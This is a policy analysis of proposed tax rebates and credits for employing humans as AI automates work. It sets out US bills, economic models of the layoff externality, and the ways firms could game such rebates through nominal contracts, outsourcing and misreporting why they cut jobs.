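In policy ideas published on 6 April 2026, OpenAI warned that AI could erode the tax base that funds programmes such as Social Security, and suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or the returns from AI. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI would pair any such increase with "wage-linked incentives that encourage firms to retain, retrain, and invest in workers", modelled on existing tax credits for research and development.

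Proposals to pay firms for employing people can work in quite different ways. A 5% credit on all wages would pay a firm with a $10 million payroll $500,000 a year, most of it a windfall if the firm would have kept most of its staff anyway. A credit could instead follow the American research credit, which pays only for spending above a baseline. A 20% credit on wages above the current $10 million would pay the firm $100,000 if its payroll rose to $10.5 million, and nothing if AI led it to cut its payroll. Equitable Growth (2021), a research organisation in Washington, proposed a tax cut for firms whose average wage growth passes a threshold. The reasoning was that a general business tax cut does little for workers if their employer would spend it on replacing them. A weakness of the wage-growth threshold is that average wages also rise when a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff.

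OpenAI has not chosen between such designs. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine them, with research grants of up to $100,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked governments for employee retention incentives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Both companies sell systems that would compete with the retained workers, although both have also suggested taxes that they might have to pay.

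According to AI Directory, a Financial Times column by Sperling proposed a "redeployment tax credit" for companies that train workers for new roles instead of laying them off. Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers* reports that the credit would cover up to 75% of apprenticeship or training costs and up to 50% of first-year wages. For a worker on $60,000 who needs $10,000 of training, the firm could get back $37,500 of the $70,000 it spends in the first year. By comparison, an employer could usually claim at most $2,400 under the Work Opportunity credit.

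Employers would have to compete for the redeployment credit. The Treasury, Commerce and Labor departments would review applications, partly to avoid paying for moves that firms would have made anyway, and would give priority to employers that apply jointly with their workers. A firm that broke its commitments to those workers would face a clawback. Sperling lists possible funding sources, including a corporate surtax, a tax on computing power and a tax on tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell their output. For larger businesses the plan would work partly as a penalty, because they would pay more tax unless they chose redeployment, job-sharing with higher wages, or AI that assists workers.

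The wage subsidy would last a year, after which the firm would pay the worker's full cost. A year is long enough to help someone learn a job the firm needs done. But if AI can do the new job too, the subsidy may only delay the layoff by a year, much as Kurzarbeit kept staff in place only while the payments lasted.

### Warner's retention grants

Warner's proposal is a complete bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026). It would allow, but not require, the Secretary of Labor to give money to states and local workforce boards, which would pass it on to employers for "retaining, redeploying, or responsibly transitioning" workers. The bill sets no amount per worker.

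An employer would first sign a compact with the Secretary. The compact would have to set targets, pay and benefit standards for redeployed workers, procedures for consulting the workers, reporting rules, and a way to recover the money if the employer doesn't meet the requirements. The employer would also submit a plan that names the group of workers, describes how AI is changing their jobs, and explains how the employer will avoid layoffs. It could spend the grant on paid training, internal moves, help finding a job, or wages.

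The bill defines a covered worker as one whose job is "expected by the employer to be materially affected" by AI or other emerging technology, so eligibility starts with the employer's own forecast. Its targets may concern "retention, redeployment, or responsible transitioning", but it does not define responsible transitioning. Although the bill contrasts the term with layoffs, a firm could plausibly meet such a target by helping people into jobs elsewhere. That may well be a good use of public money, but it would not be a rebate for employing people.

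The bill also tries to rule out windfalls by requiring grants to "supplement and not supplant" other spending on the workforce, including the employer's own. To enforce this, officials would need to know how much the employer would have spent without the grant.

Warner would raise the money by ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres. This tax rule lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that installs $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in the first year by deducting everything at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $42 million a year, so the Treasury would collect $168 million more in the first year and $42 million less in each of the next four. Most of the new revenue would therefore come from companies paying tax earlier. The annual transfers to the fund would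 shrink if data centre construction slowed. The transfers and the grants would end five years after the bill became law.

### Paying for training

The AI Workforce Training Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in February 2026, would give firms a tax credit for 30% of the cost of teaching employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee per year (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, 2026). A firm would reach the maximum by spending about $8,300 on one employee in a year. Both accredited courses and in-house instruction would qualify.

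As its sponsors describe it, the credit does not depend on whether the worker stays. A firm could train 50 people in March, dismiss 20 of them in June and keep the money for all 50. Training might also speed up dismissals, since 30 people who have learned to use AI well may be able to do the work of 50. Training could instead make the staff worth keeping.

Training credits predate the current worry about AI. Fitzpayne and Pollack (2018), of the Aspen Institute's Future of Work Initiative, promoted a Worker Training Tax Credit that the initiative had first proposed in 2017. They modelled it on the research credit, limited it to low- and middle-income workers, and pointed to a steady decline in employers' spending on training. The Investing in American Workers Act, a bill from Warner and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, covers training that leads to a recognised credential, according to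 MeriTalk.

Representative Sam Liccardo's SKILL Act would pay an employer that supports a college training programme $2,500 for each student who completes it and another $2,500 for each graduate it hires, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). The yearly budget of $500 million would cover 100,000 graduates if their sponsors hired all of them. The second payment is an ordinary hiring credit, so the Wisconsin evidence on windfall applies to it more directly than to anything else in the AI debate. The bill's one advantage over the Work Opportunity credit is that an employer that has helped to design a course will probably know which applicants took it.

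Some governments have already tied tax relief to jobs or payroll without mentioning AI. American states did this with hiring credits. *Who Benefits from Tax Incentives?* (2021) describes a large French corporate tax credit that depended on the share of a firm's payroll going to workers below a wage threshold. Two firms with the same wage bill could therefore receive very different sums.

### Taxing AI and creating jobs elsewhere

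Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would not pay private firms to employ people. According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, non-profits, unions and colleges to create jobs in areas such as housing, childcare and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme could grow when more people needed work.

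The tax rate would rise with unemployment from any cause, so AI companies would pay more in a recession that began with a banking crisis, even if AI had put nobody out of work. The tax could also raise a lot of money without AI replacing millions of workers, because people could buy a lot of AI for uses that replace nobody, and the tax would apply to those sales too. One supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, argues instead that it would raise little if AI turns out not to replace millions of workers.

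Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would also start from a tax. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. In his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters call the fund the AI Horizon Fund and say it would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. A separate bill from Senator Ron Wyden would help workers directly by doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

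| Proposal | What earns a firm money | Source of the money | Status, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wage-linked incentives | Retaining, retraining and investing in workers | Perhaps taxes on capital or AI returns | Idea |
| Sperling's redeployment credit | Training, and a year's wages in a new job | Corporate surtax, token tax or similar | Idea |
| Warner's transition fund | A plan and targets agreed with officials | Slower tax deductions for AI data centres | Bill |
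| Gottheimer and Lawler's training credit | Teaching employees about AI | Lower tax receipts | Bill |
| Liccardo's SKILL Act | Students who finish a course, and graduates hired | Lower tax receipts, $500 million a year | Bill |
| Casar's AI tax | Nothing | AI companies | Bill |
| Kelly's trust fund | Nothing for headcount | Big technology companies | Bill |

Sperling, who joined the press call for Casar's bill, argues in *On AI* (2026) for paying for jobs instead of simply sending people money. He says that equal payments to everyone undervalue the purpose and social connection people get from work, and would use up the money needed to create jobs. He adds that full employment gives workers the bargaining power to claim a share of AI's gains. He also recalls that Franklin Roosevelt chose work programmes even though his aides told him cheques would cost less. Sperling's argument supports jobs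 in which people do something useful, but not nominal jobs, which provide an income without the purpose.

### The layoff externality

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give an economic argument for intervening that would hold even if policymakers cared only about profits. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales, because some of that spending would have gone to its competitors. Economists call such a cost to others an externality.

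In their model a sector has *N* identical firms. Each task needs either a worker, who costs *w*, or AI, which costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each extra task is harder to hand over than the last. If the firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, handing over the next one costs a further *k*α. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending:

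ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Every firm sells at the same price, so each loses ℓ/*N*. A firm maximizing its own profit automates until *k*α = *s* − ℓ/*N*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, ℓ, and stop when *k*α = *s* − ℓ.

The paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $50,000, show how large the gap can be. AI costs $15,000 per task, so automating a task saves a firm $35,000. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half of their income in the sector, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by $17,500, or $2,500 for each of seven firms. If *k* is $50,000, a firm acting alone automates 65% of its tasks, while the seven would choose 35% if they decided together.

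Both the firms and the workers lose from this. Per 100 tasks, each firm earns about $81,000 more than with no automation, but would earn about $306,000 more if all seven stopped at 35%. A promise to stop there would not hold, because each firm earns more by automating 65% whatever its rivals do. A columnist in The Telegraph (2026) who wants firms to transfer shares to the workers they displace argues that a company that erodes its customers' income "will eventually put itself out of business". In the model, a firm can foresee this and still automate, because its competitors bear six-sevenths of the damage.

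Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount of the loss the firm ignores, here $15,000. With the tax, each firm automates 35% of its tasks. They also test five other policies. A universal basic income and a tax on profits don't reduce automation, because neither changes the gain from automating one more task. Retraining helps by raising η. Profit-sharing helps a little, but with the values above, even giving workers all of the profits would lower automation only from 65% to about 61%. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff fails because their deal does not account for the sales that rivals lose.

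The argument depends on η being below one. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to spending, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that people who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. That is good evidence about the people laid off, but a new technology can also raise the wages of people who were never laid off, by lowering prices or creating new kinds of work. In November 2026 Sperling put American unemployment at 4.1%, which he called very low. The model also has no central bank, which could cut interest rates when spending fell. The paper gives a coherent reason for a tax, but the size of the tax, and whether it should be a subsidy instead, depend on quantities that nobody has yet measured for AI.

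### When a subsidy works like a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's list of policies does not include paying firms for the workers they keep. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, works out when such a payment has the same effect as a tax on automation. Let *a* be the amount of automation and *H*(*a*) the amount of human work the firm still pays for. With a tax of τ per unit of automation and a subsidy of σ per unit of human work, the firm's net payment to the government is

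*P*(*a*) = τ*a* − σ*H*(*a*)

For each extra unit of automation, the firm pays τ in tax and loses σ in subsidy for every unit of human work (*H*) it cuts. The subsidy alone therefore discourages automation as much as the tax alone if σ times the fall in *H* equals τ. For example, if one unit of automation removes half a job, the subsidy per job must be twice the tax per unit of automation. Bayraktar stresses that the two policies are equivalent "only at the target margin" and can differ in their cost to the government and in who gains.

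In the seven-firm example, each automated task removes one worker, so a subsidy of $15,000 per worker has the same effect on automation as the $15,000 tax. For every 100 tasks, both lower the number automated from 65 to 35. The tax raises $525,000 from the 35 automated tasks, while the subsidy costs $975,000 because the government pays it for all 65 workers, including the 35 whom the firm would have kept anyway. The windfall share is 54%, and each of the 30 saved jobs costs $32,500.

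The subsidy also leaves each firm $1.5 million better off per 100 tasks than the tax does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that higher profits attract new firms when firms can enter the market freely, and that the gap between actual and ideal automation widens as the number of firms grows. A permanent rebate could therefore undo some of its own effect by attracting more firms.

Bayraktar's condition also implies that a subsidy discourages automation only if automation reduces paid human work. In his scenarios, automation displaces low-skilled work but increases demand for high-skilled work. A software company that hires more engineers as it automates would collect more from a general wage subsidy the more it automated. Whether a government should want less automation also depends on the scenario. Compared with an economy without automation, consumption falls by more than half in the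 scenario where AI does most harm to low-skilled workers, and is 18% higher in the one where productivity gains dominate. Bayraktar places the American economy close to the boundary between the two, using inputs that the paper describes as sensitivity values, not estimates.

A subsidy has a practical advantage because employers already report wages for payroll tax, while nobody reports automated tasks. Casar's tax is based on token sales instead, including sales to people whom AI helps without replacing anyone. A company using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, so officials would have to decide why its wage bill had fallen.

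### Does the tax system already favour machines?

Another argument for a rebate is that governments tax workers more heavily than the machines that replace them. In The American Prospect, Casar writes that the United States taxes wages but not AI, so a firm that automates a job saves payroll tax. Employers pay 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. A firm could therefore pay up to $64,590 for an AI service that does the same work before it cost more than the employee.

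Roughly 85% of American federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work, according to an article in IPS Journal. This overstates the burden on work, because the personal income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and the profits of many businesses. In a more careful comparison in 2020, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5–33.5% on labour and only about 5% on equipment and software after the tax cuts of 2017. They concluded that the tax system encourages too much automation.

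The tax analyst Adam Michel and the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, dispute that the system is biased in this way. A firm deducts wages from its profits as soon as it pays them, so letting it deduct equipment immediately treats the two alike. Money spent on AI is still taxed, as wages and profits at the companies that supply it. Payroll taxes also buy workers pension rights, so they are partly deferred pay.

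Whether the payroll tax encourages firms to automate depends largely on who bears it. If the tax lowers workers' pay by its full amount, employing someone costs the firm no more than it would without the tax, so the firm has no extra reason to automate. If pay does not adjust, as is likely near the minimum wage, the firm bears the cost and has more reason to automate.

Even if the bias is real, it would justify only a modest rebate. Refunding the employer's payroll tax would give firms 7.65% of wages, while the subsidy in the seven-firm example is 30% and Sperling's credit would pay up to 50% for a year.

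## How would firms game a rebate for human employment?

Under most designs, a firm would do best to replace every worker whose job AI can do much more cheaply and collect the rebate on everyone else. If the rebate depended on headcount, the firm could also hire people cheaply to do nothing. These are inferences from older schemes and arithmetic, because nobody appears to have studied a human-employment rebate in operation. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that keep staff and move them into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It warns that such credits would have to overcome noncompliance and fraud. For this it cites a 2003 government report on the American law requiring notice of mass layoffs and an article about fraud in a pandemic relief programme.

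### One firm, three rebates

Suppose an invented firm has 1,000 employees, each costing $80,000 a year. AI can do the work of 400 of them for $20,000 each, so replacing those 400 saves $60,000 a job, or $24 million a year. AI cannot yet do the work of the other 600. The firm can also hire someone on a nominal part-time contract for $8,000 a year.

Suppose the government pays $15,000 a year for each employee. Each of the 400 jobs that AI could do would then cost the firm $65,000 after the rebate, still $45,000 more than AI, so the firm cuts all 400. It also collects $9 million for the other 600 jobs, which it would have kept anyway. The firm can then hire 400 people on nominal contracts, collect $15,000 for each and make $7,000 a head. Its headcount is back at 1,000 and the government has paid $15 million, but the rebate has saved no jobs. Unless the rules cap the number of employees a firm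 can claim for, it has reason to add more, since 10,000 nominal contracts would earn it $70 million.

A rebate of 20% of payroll removes this temptation, because a nominal contract would cost the firm $8,000 and bring in only $1,600. But a real employee would still cost $64,000 after the rebate, against $20,000 for AI, so the firm would still cut the 400 jobs. The government would then pay the firm $9.6 million, on the $48 million payroll of its remaining staff, without saving any jobs.

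Now suppose the government pays the firm $20 million if it has at least 900 employees on a set date. After automating, the firm has 600 and needs 300 more. It could keep 300 of the workers it had planned to replace, which would cost it $18 million in lost savings and leave it $2 million better off. The rebate would then save 300 real jobs for about $67,000 each. But if the firm instead signed 300 people to nominal contracts, it would spend only $2.4 million and be $17.6 million better off.

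Even if the rules forbid contracts without real work, the firm may prefer them. If the only penalty is repaying the $20 million, the firm does better on average with these contracts unless officials detect more than 78% of them. Adding a fine of another $20 million lowers that threshold to 39%.

| Rebate | Keeping staff whom AI could replace | Hiring on nominal contracts | Real jobs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
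| $15,000 per head | Costs the firm $45,000 a job | Earns $7,000 each | 0 |
| 20% of payroll | Costs the firm $44,000 a job | Loses $6,400 each | 0 |
| $20 million for 900 heads | Earns $2 million for 300 staff | Earns $17.6 million for 300 contracts | 300 if the firm complies honestly, 0 if it does not |

To save all 400 jobs, the government would have to pay $60,000 per employee, or 75% of payroll. It would pay this for all 1,000 employees, so the total would be $60 million, or $150,000 for each job saved. At $60,000 per employee, the firm would earn $52,000 on each nominal contract.

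The example is harsher than reality in giving all 400 jobs the same cost gap. If the cost of AI instead ranged evenly from $20,000 to $80,000 across those jobs, a rebate of $15,000 per worker would save the 100 jobs where AI was only slightly cheaper than a person. The government would pay $10.5 million for 700 jobs, or $105,000 for each one saved, even before the firm signed any nominal contracts. The equivalence between a subsidy and an automation tax in the previous section depends on marginal jobs like these.

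### A rebate that has to keep growing

Furlough and Kurzarbeit paid firms to keep workers until work returned, but displacement by AI may be permanent. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November 2026 that it plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A firm is unlikely to reverse a reduction planned over four years just because sales pick up. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for support that governments later withdraw, from an enduring restructuring in which demand for human labour stays much lower. It does not claim to know which will happen.

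So far the American figures show neither clearly. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). In July the labour economist Liya Palagashvili, citing a survey-based study, told a Senate subcommittee that about 95% of firms using AI report no change in total employment (Palagashvili, *AI and the American Workforce*, 2026). If that is right, a general rebate paid today would be almost entirely windfall, because AI threatens few of the jobs the rebate would cover.

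A rebate that works at first may also stop working. In the example, the $20 million bonus makes it worth keeping 300 real workers only if replacing each of them would save less than about $66,700. The saving would exceed that if the cost of AI fell from $20,000 to $13,000 a job, or after three years of 3% pay rises even if AI got no cheaper. The firm would then do better to replace all 400 workers than to keep 300 for the bonus, but it would still gain $17.6 million from nominal contracts.

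The government could raise the rebate as AI gets cheaper. Suppose AI comes to cost $5,000 a job and can do 900 of the 1,000 jobs. Saving those 900 would take a rebate of $75,000 on every job, or $75 million a year. The cost per job saved would fall from $150,000 to about $83,000, because only 100 jobs would be safe without the rebate and the windfall share would drop from 60% to 10%. But the government would be paying 94% of the wage bill indefinitely. An idle employee would cost the firm only $5,000 a year, so it would have little reason to make sure the person had work to do. Many firms were in a similar position on furlough, but only for months.

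Ending such a rebate would cause the job losses it had postponed to happen all at once. Anthropic expects governments to phase out some of its proposed measures if demand for labour fell permanently, because those measures could make matters worse. It also notes that retention incentives can prop up unproductive firms, citing Giupponi and Landais's study of short-time work in Italy.

### Losing jobs without a layoff

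A government might try to avoid nominal contracts by paying firms for not dismissing anyone instead of for headcount. A firm could follow that rule and still shrink by not replacing people who leave voluntarily. If 10% of the example firm's staff left each year and it replaced none of them, it would go from 1,000 employees to about 590 in five years.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It simulates a labour market in which AI workers, at 70% of the human wage, compete with people for openings. The simulated firms started with 250 positions. When they could dismiss people, the arrival of AI lowered human employment by 12.2 workers. When they could not, employment still fell by 5.0, because AI workers filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. About 40% of the loss therefore came through hiring. That share depends on the simulation's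 settings, such as the price of AI and how firms screen applicants, so it is not a forecast.

When firms hire less, the people who lose out are mostly those looking for a first job or a new one. A firm would have nothing to declare about them, because they never worked there. Palagashvili finds the clearest signs of trouble among people aged 22 to 25 entering occupations highly exposed to AI, though she is unsure how much of this is due to AI.

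### Paying people to approve what AI does

A firm that needs a subsidised employee to look useful could have them supervise an AI system. Some of these jobs are real. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as including the ability to notice anomalies, avoid trusting the system too much, and override its output. In the United States, California and other states require human judgement when algorithms shape sensitive decisions such as health insurance benefits, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). If the law already requires someone to hold the job, a rebate for it is a windfall, but a person who only clicks "approve" is a harder case.

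Human oversight can become nominal even when a firm intends it to be real. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Someone who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If 2,000 cases arrive, the same person has about 14 seconds for each. The firm could describe both jobs in the same words on a claim form, since in each the employee approves AI decisions.

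An inspector with access to the system's logs could catch a reviewer who takes 14 seconds per case. Slow reviews are harder to judge when the AI is reliable. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a diligent reviewer handling 96 cases a day would find one about every ten working days. If it makes one in 100,000, the same reviewer would find one about every four years. Until then, the logs of a diligent reviewer and one who never reads the cases could look identical, because both approve every case.

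Firms mostly use AI for a task once it performs well, which makes it difficult to oversee effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that asked workshop participants to oversee an automated exam-marking system, starts from evidence that people cannot make such systems more accurate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that, as AI becomes more reliable, paying people enough to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive. An employer might therefore stop expecting real oversight and keep the overseer only for the rebate.

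Retained jobs could also become nominal without anyone planning it. Suppose the example firm keeps an $80,000 employee to qualify for its bonus. While AI would cost $20,000 to do that person's work, the firm saves $20,000 by having the employee do it. Once AI costs $1,000, the firm saves only $1,000 that way. If AI is also faster or makes fewer mistakes, the firm will probably have AI do the work and ask the employee to check it, for ordinary business reasons. As the AI improves, the employee will have less and less to check, and there will be no specific date on which the job became nominal.

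Officials could audit a sample of approvals to detect rubber-stamping, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. That would show whether the reviewer had read the cases, but not whether the work was worth a salary.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that companies already use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the person does. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A rebate would add a payment to the reputational benefit, giving firms a reason to put even more people in the loop in name only.

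### Buying AI's work from outside

Legislators who wanted to reward firms for relying on people might use a ratio instead of a headcount. Suppose a firm received a rebate worth 20% of its payroll if it spent at least $10 on wages for every $1 on AI. After replacing 400 workers, the example firm would spend $48 million on wages and $8 million on AI, a ratio of six to one, and would not qualify.

The firm could qualify for the rebate by cancelling its AI contracts and buying finished work, such as processed invoices or answered customer calls, from a supplier that uses AI. If the supplier charged 10% more than the firm had been paying for AI, the service would cost $8.8 million. The firm's accounts would show no spending on AI, and it would collect $9.6 million on its remaining payroll, but the 400 jobs would still be gone. The supplier would employ few people and receive no rebate, which would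 leave it no worse off.

Casar expects companies to try something similar with his proposed tax on AI. In The American Prospect, he suggests measuring the underlying computing power as well as tokens so that companies cannot avoid the tax by manipulating token counts.

A ratio of payroll to revenue would be harder to satisfy by outsourcing, because bought-in work does not add to payroll, but a firm could raise the ratio by merging with a more labor-intensive one. Suppose the government pays 10% of payroll to any firm that spends at least half its revenue on wages. The example firm has revenue of $120 million, so its $48 million payroll is 40% and it gets nothing. It buys a cleaning company with revenue of $50 million and a payroll of $40 million, which had been receiving $4 million a year. The merged firm spends $88 million of its $170 million revenue on wages, just under 52%, and receives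 $8.8 million. That is $4.8 million a year more than the two firms received before, although everyone is doing the same work.

The firm might not need to buy another company, because it could move its 600 employees into a subsidiary that charges the parent company for their labour. The subsidiary would spend nearly all its revenue on wages, so it would qualify for $4.8 million by itself. The government could treat related companies as one, but the cleaning company example shows that this rule rewards mergers.

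These manoeuvres are conjecture. The closest documented behaviour is the splitting of British workforces into thousands of tiny companies, the opposite of merging, because the reliefs favoured small employers. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* similarly predicts that its proposed corporate tax, with higher rates for more profitable firms, would give companies a strong incentive to split into smaller legal entities.

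Work may already be leaving payrolls without any subsidy. Palagashvili reports that solo self-employment rose 20% in the ten occupations most exposed to AI between 2022–2023 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Applications to start businesses that seemed unlikely to hire anyone rose 26.8% in exposed sectors between early 2024 and early 2026, while applications from likely employers in those sectors fell 6.4%. She stresses that these figures do not show that AI caused the shift. If it continues, a payroll-based rebate would give firms a reason to put these independent workers back on the payroll, and their jobs would count as new in the official figures.

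### Who decides whether AI caused a layoff?

Governments could reduce windfall by paying only for jobs that AI threatens, or by charging firms only for layoffs that AI causes. Warner's bill partly does this by covering workers whose jobs the employer expects AI to affect. But employers decide what to blame, and they already give different accounts to different audiences.

In March 2025 the New York Department of Labor added a question to the form that employers file before a mass layoff. The National Law Review explains that employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none ticked the box. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the companies that filed, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*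 (2026). All three have discussed adopting AI tools.

In public, employers gave a very different account, attributing 142,393 announced American job cuts to AI through November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts, according to Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. In the first three months of 2026, Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs, Amazon 16,000, Dell 11,000, Block 4,000 and Meta more than 2,000. Almost all of them gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026).

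Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation. The public figures cover the whole country, and a company that cuts staff to pay for AI investment could reasonably call that AI-related restructuring but leave the automation box empty. New York also did not make clear what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that until it does, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Still, zero out of more than 160 is hard to reconcile with one cut in five.

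Firms have reasons to publicly exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Oxford Economics, a research firm, argued in January 2026 that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Others may blame AI because blaming tariffs could cause political trouble, according to a comment in HRD's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but added that some displacement is real (Fortune, February 2026). Carl-Benedikt Frey, a professor who studies automation, told The Irish Times (2026) that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating a lot of work.

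A rebate or tax tied to AI's effect on jobs would give firms a financial reason to choose how they describe that effect. If a government charged $5,000 for each layoff that AI caused, a firm cutting 100 jobs would save $500,000 by blaming weak sales. If it paid $15,000 for each retained job that AI threatened, the same firm could claim $1.5 million by describing 100 ordinary jobs as threatened. Neither statement need be a clear lie. A firm may cut staff because sales have fallen and manage without them because AI helps those who remain, so even an investigator who read every email might find that both weak sales and AI played a part.

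New disclosure laws will produce more reports on whether AI caused layoffs, though not necessarily more accurate ones. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to report whether layoffs are connected to AI. From July 2027, California will require employers to tell workers when AI causes a mass layoff, but the state did not change the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026 would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills, treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

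Firms may report somewhat more honestly when no subsidy depends on the report, since they gain less by misstating the facts. But New York's blank boxes suggest that firms avoid the admission even when it costs them nothing directly. Brookings notes that New York legislators have also proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or withholding subsidies from them, which would give firms a financial reason to leave the box empty.

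### Would wage records solve the problem?

Supporters of a rebate can fairly reply that furlough was unusually easy to abuse because officials could not see whether people were working. A rebate could instead depend on wages, which firms report for each named employee and owe tax on.

Wage records do make it harder to invent employees. If a firm reports a fictitious worker on $80,000 and claims a 20% rebate, it receives $16,000 but owes $12,240 in employer and employee payroll taxes, which total 15.3% of the wage. This protection weakens as the rebate grows. At the 75% needed to save the 400 jobs, the firm would receive $60,000 and still owe $12,240.

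The records also cannot show that a rebate has achieved anything. In the example, they would list every nominal contract with the right name and wage, but the $9.6 million rebate on 20% of payroll would save no jobs. An owner who manages a business could take next year's profits as salary. This would raise the payroll, and the records would be accurate, but nobody's work would change.

Other official data would not fill the gap. Palagashvili told the senators that federal household surveys record a person's occupation but not how AI is changing the tasks within the job. Payroll data miss people who have left for independent work. An official could therefore confirm that a firm paid 1,000 people without knowing how many did work that AI could not have done for less.

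A wage-based rebate should lead to less fraud than British furlough did. But it has to be a modest percentage of wages to discourage nominal contracts, and that is too little to save a job that AI can do for a quarter of the cost.

### Nominal jobs as a way of paying people

Some people would accept jobs that exist only on paper. If AI eventually does most useful work, people will still need incomes, and such jobs are one way to provide them. Employers already have systems for paying monthly wages. In the United States, a job may also bring health insurance, which a government cheque does not. Voters might support wages more readily than cash for people without work.

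Whatever the merits of subsidizing human employment, a flat rebate is a poor way to do it. The government pays $15,000 for each nominal contract, of which the worker receives less than $8,000 and the firm keeps $7,000. The bonus for reaching 900 heads is far worse. Of the $20 million, the firm spends $2.4 million on the 300 nominal workers and keeps the other $17.6 million. Splitting the full bonus equally among those workers would give each about $66,700 instead of $8,000. Contracts this small are also unlikely to come with health insurance.

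The government could pass more of the money to workers by refunding nearly all of each wage. But if it paid the whole cost of a job, it could ask for something useful in return, as Casar's proposed grants would. Private employers would also choose who received the income. In the UAE, brokers have charged a commission for sham posts, and an employer anywhere could favour relatives or threaten to end the contract of anyone who complained. A person who had never found a first job would depend on some firm having a target to meet.

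Brookings, like Sperling, objects that cash does not replace the purpose and social connection people get from work. Nominal jobs are not clearly better. They might provide some company and a routine, as they did for Foxconn's idle recruits, but no purpose.

Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could, in the longer term, entrench the link between income and employment just when a society with much less work needed to loosen it. A large system of nominal jobs would be a clear example, because millions of people would have to keep turning up, or pretending to, in order to be paid, and the firms that kept part of the money would have a strong reason to lobby for the system to continue.

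## Which rules limit gaming, and what do they cost?

Strict rules can stop much of the gaming described so far, but they exclude firms that would have used the money well and do little about windfall. Australia's JobMaker Hiring Credit, which began in October 2020 to support young jobseekers, shows the trade-off. An employer could claim only if both its headcount and its payroll had risen. The government expected the credit to support about 450,000 jobs. After eleven months, employers had claimed for 5,278 people.

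### A credit with almost every safeguard

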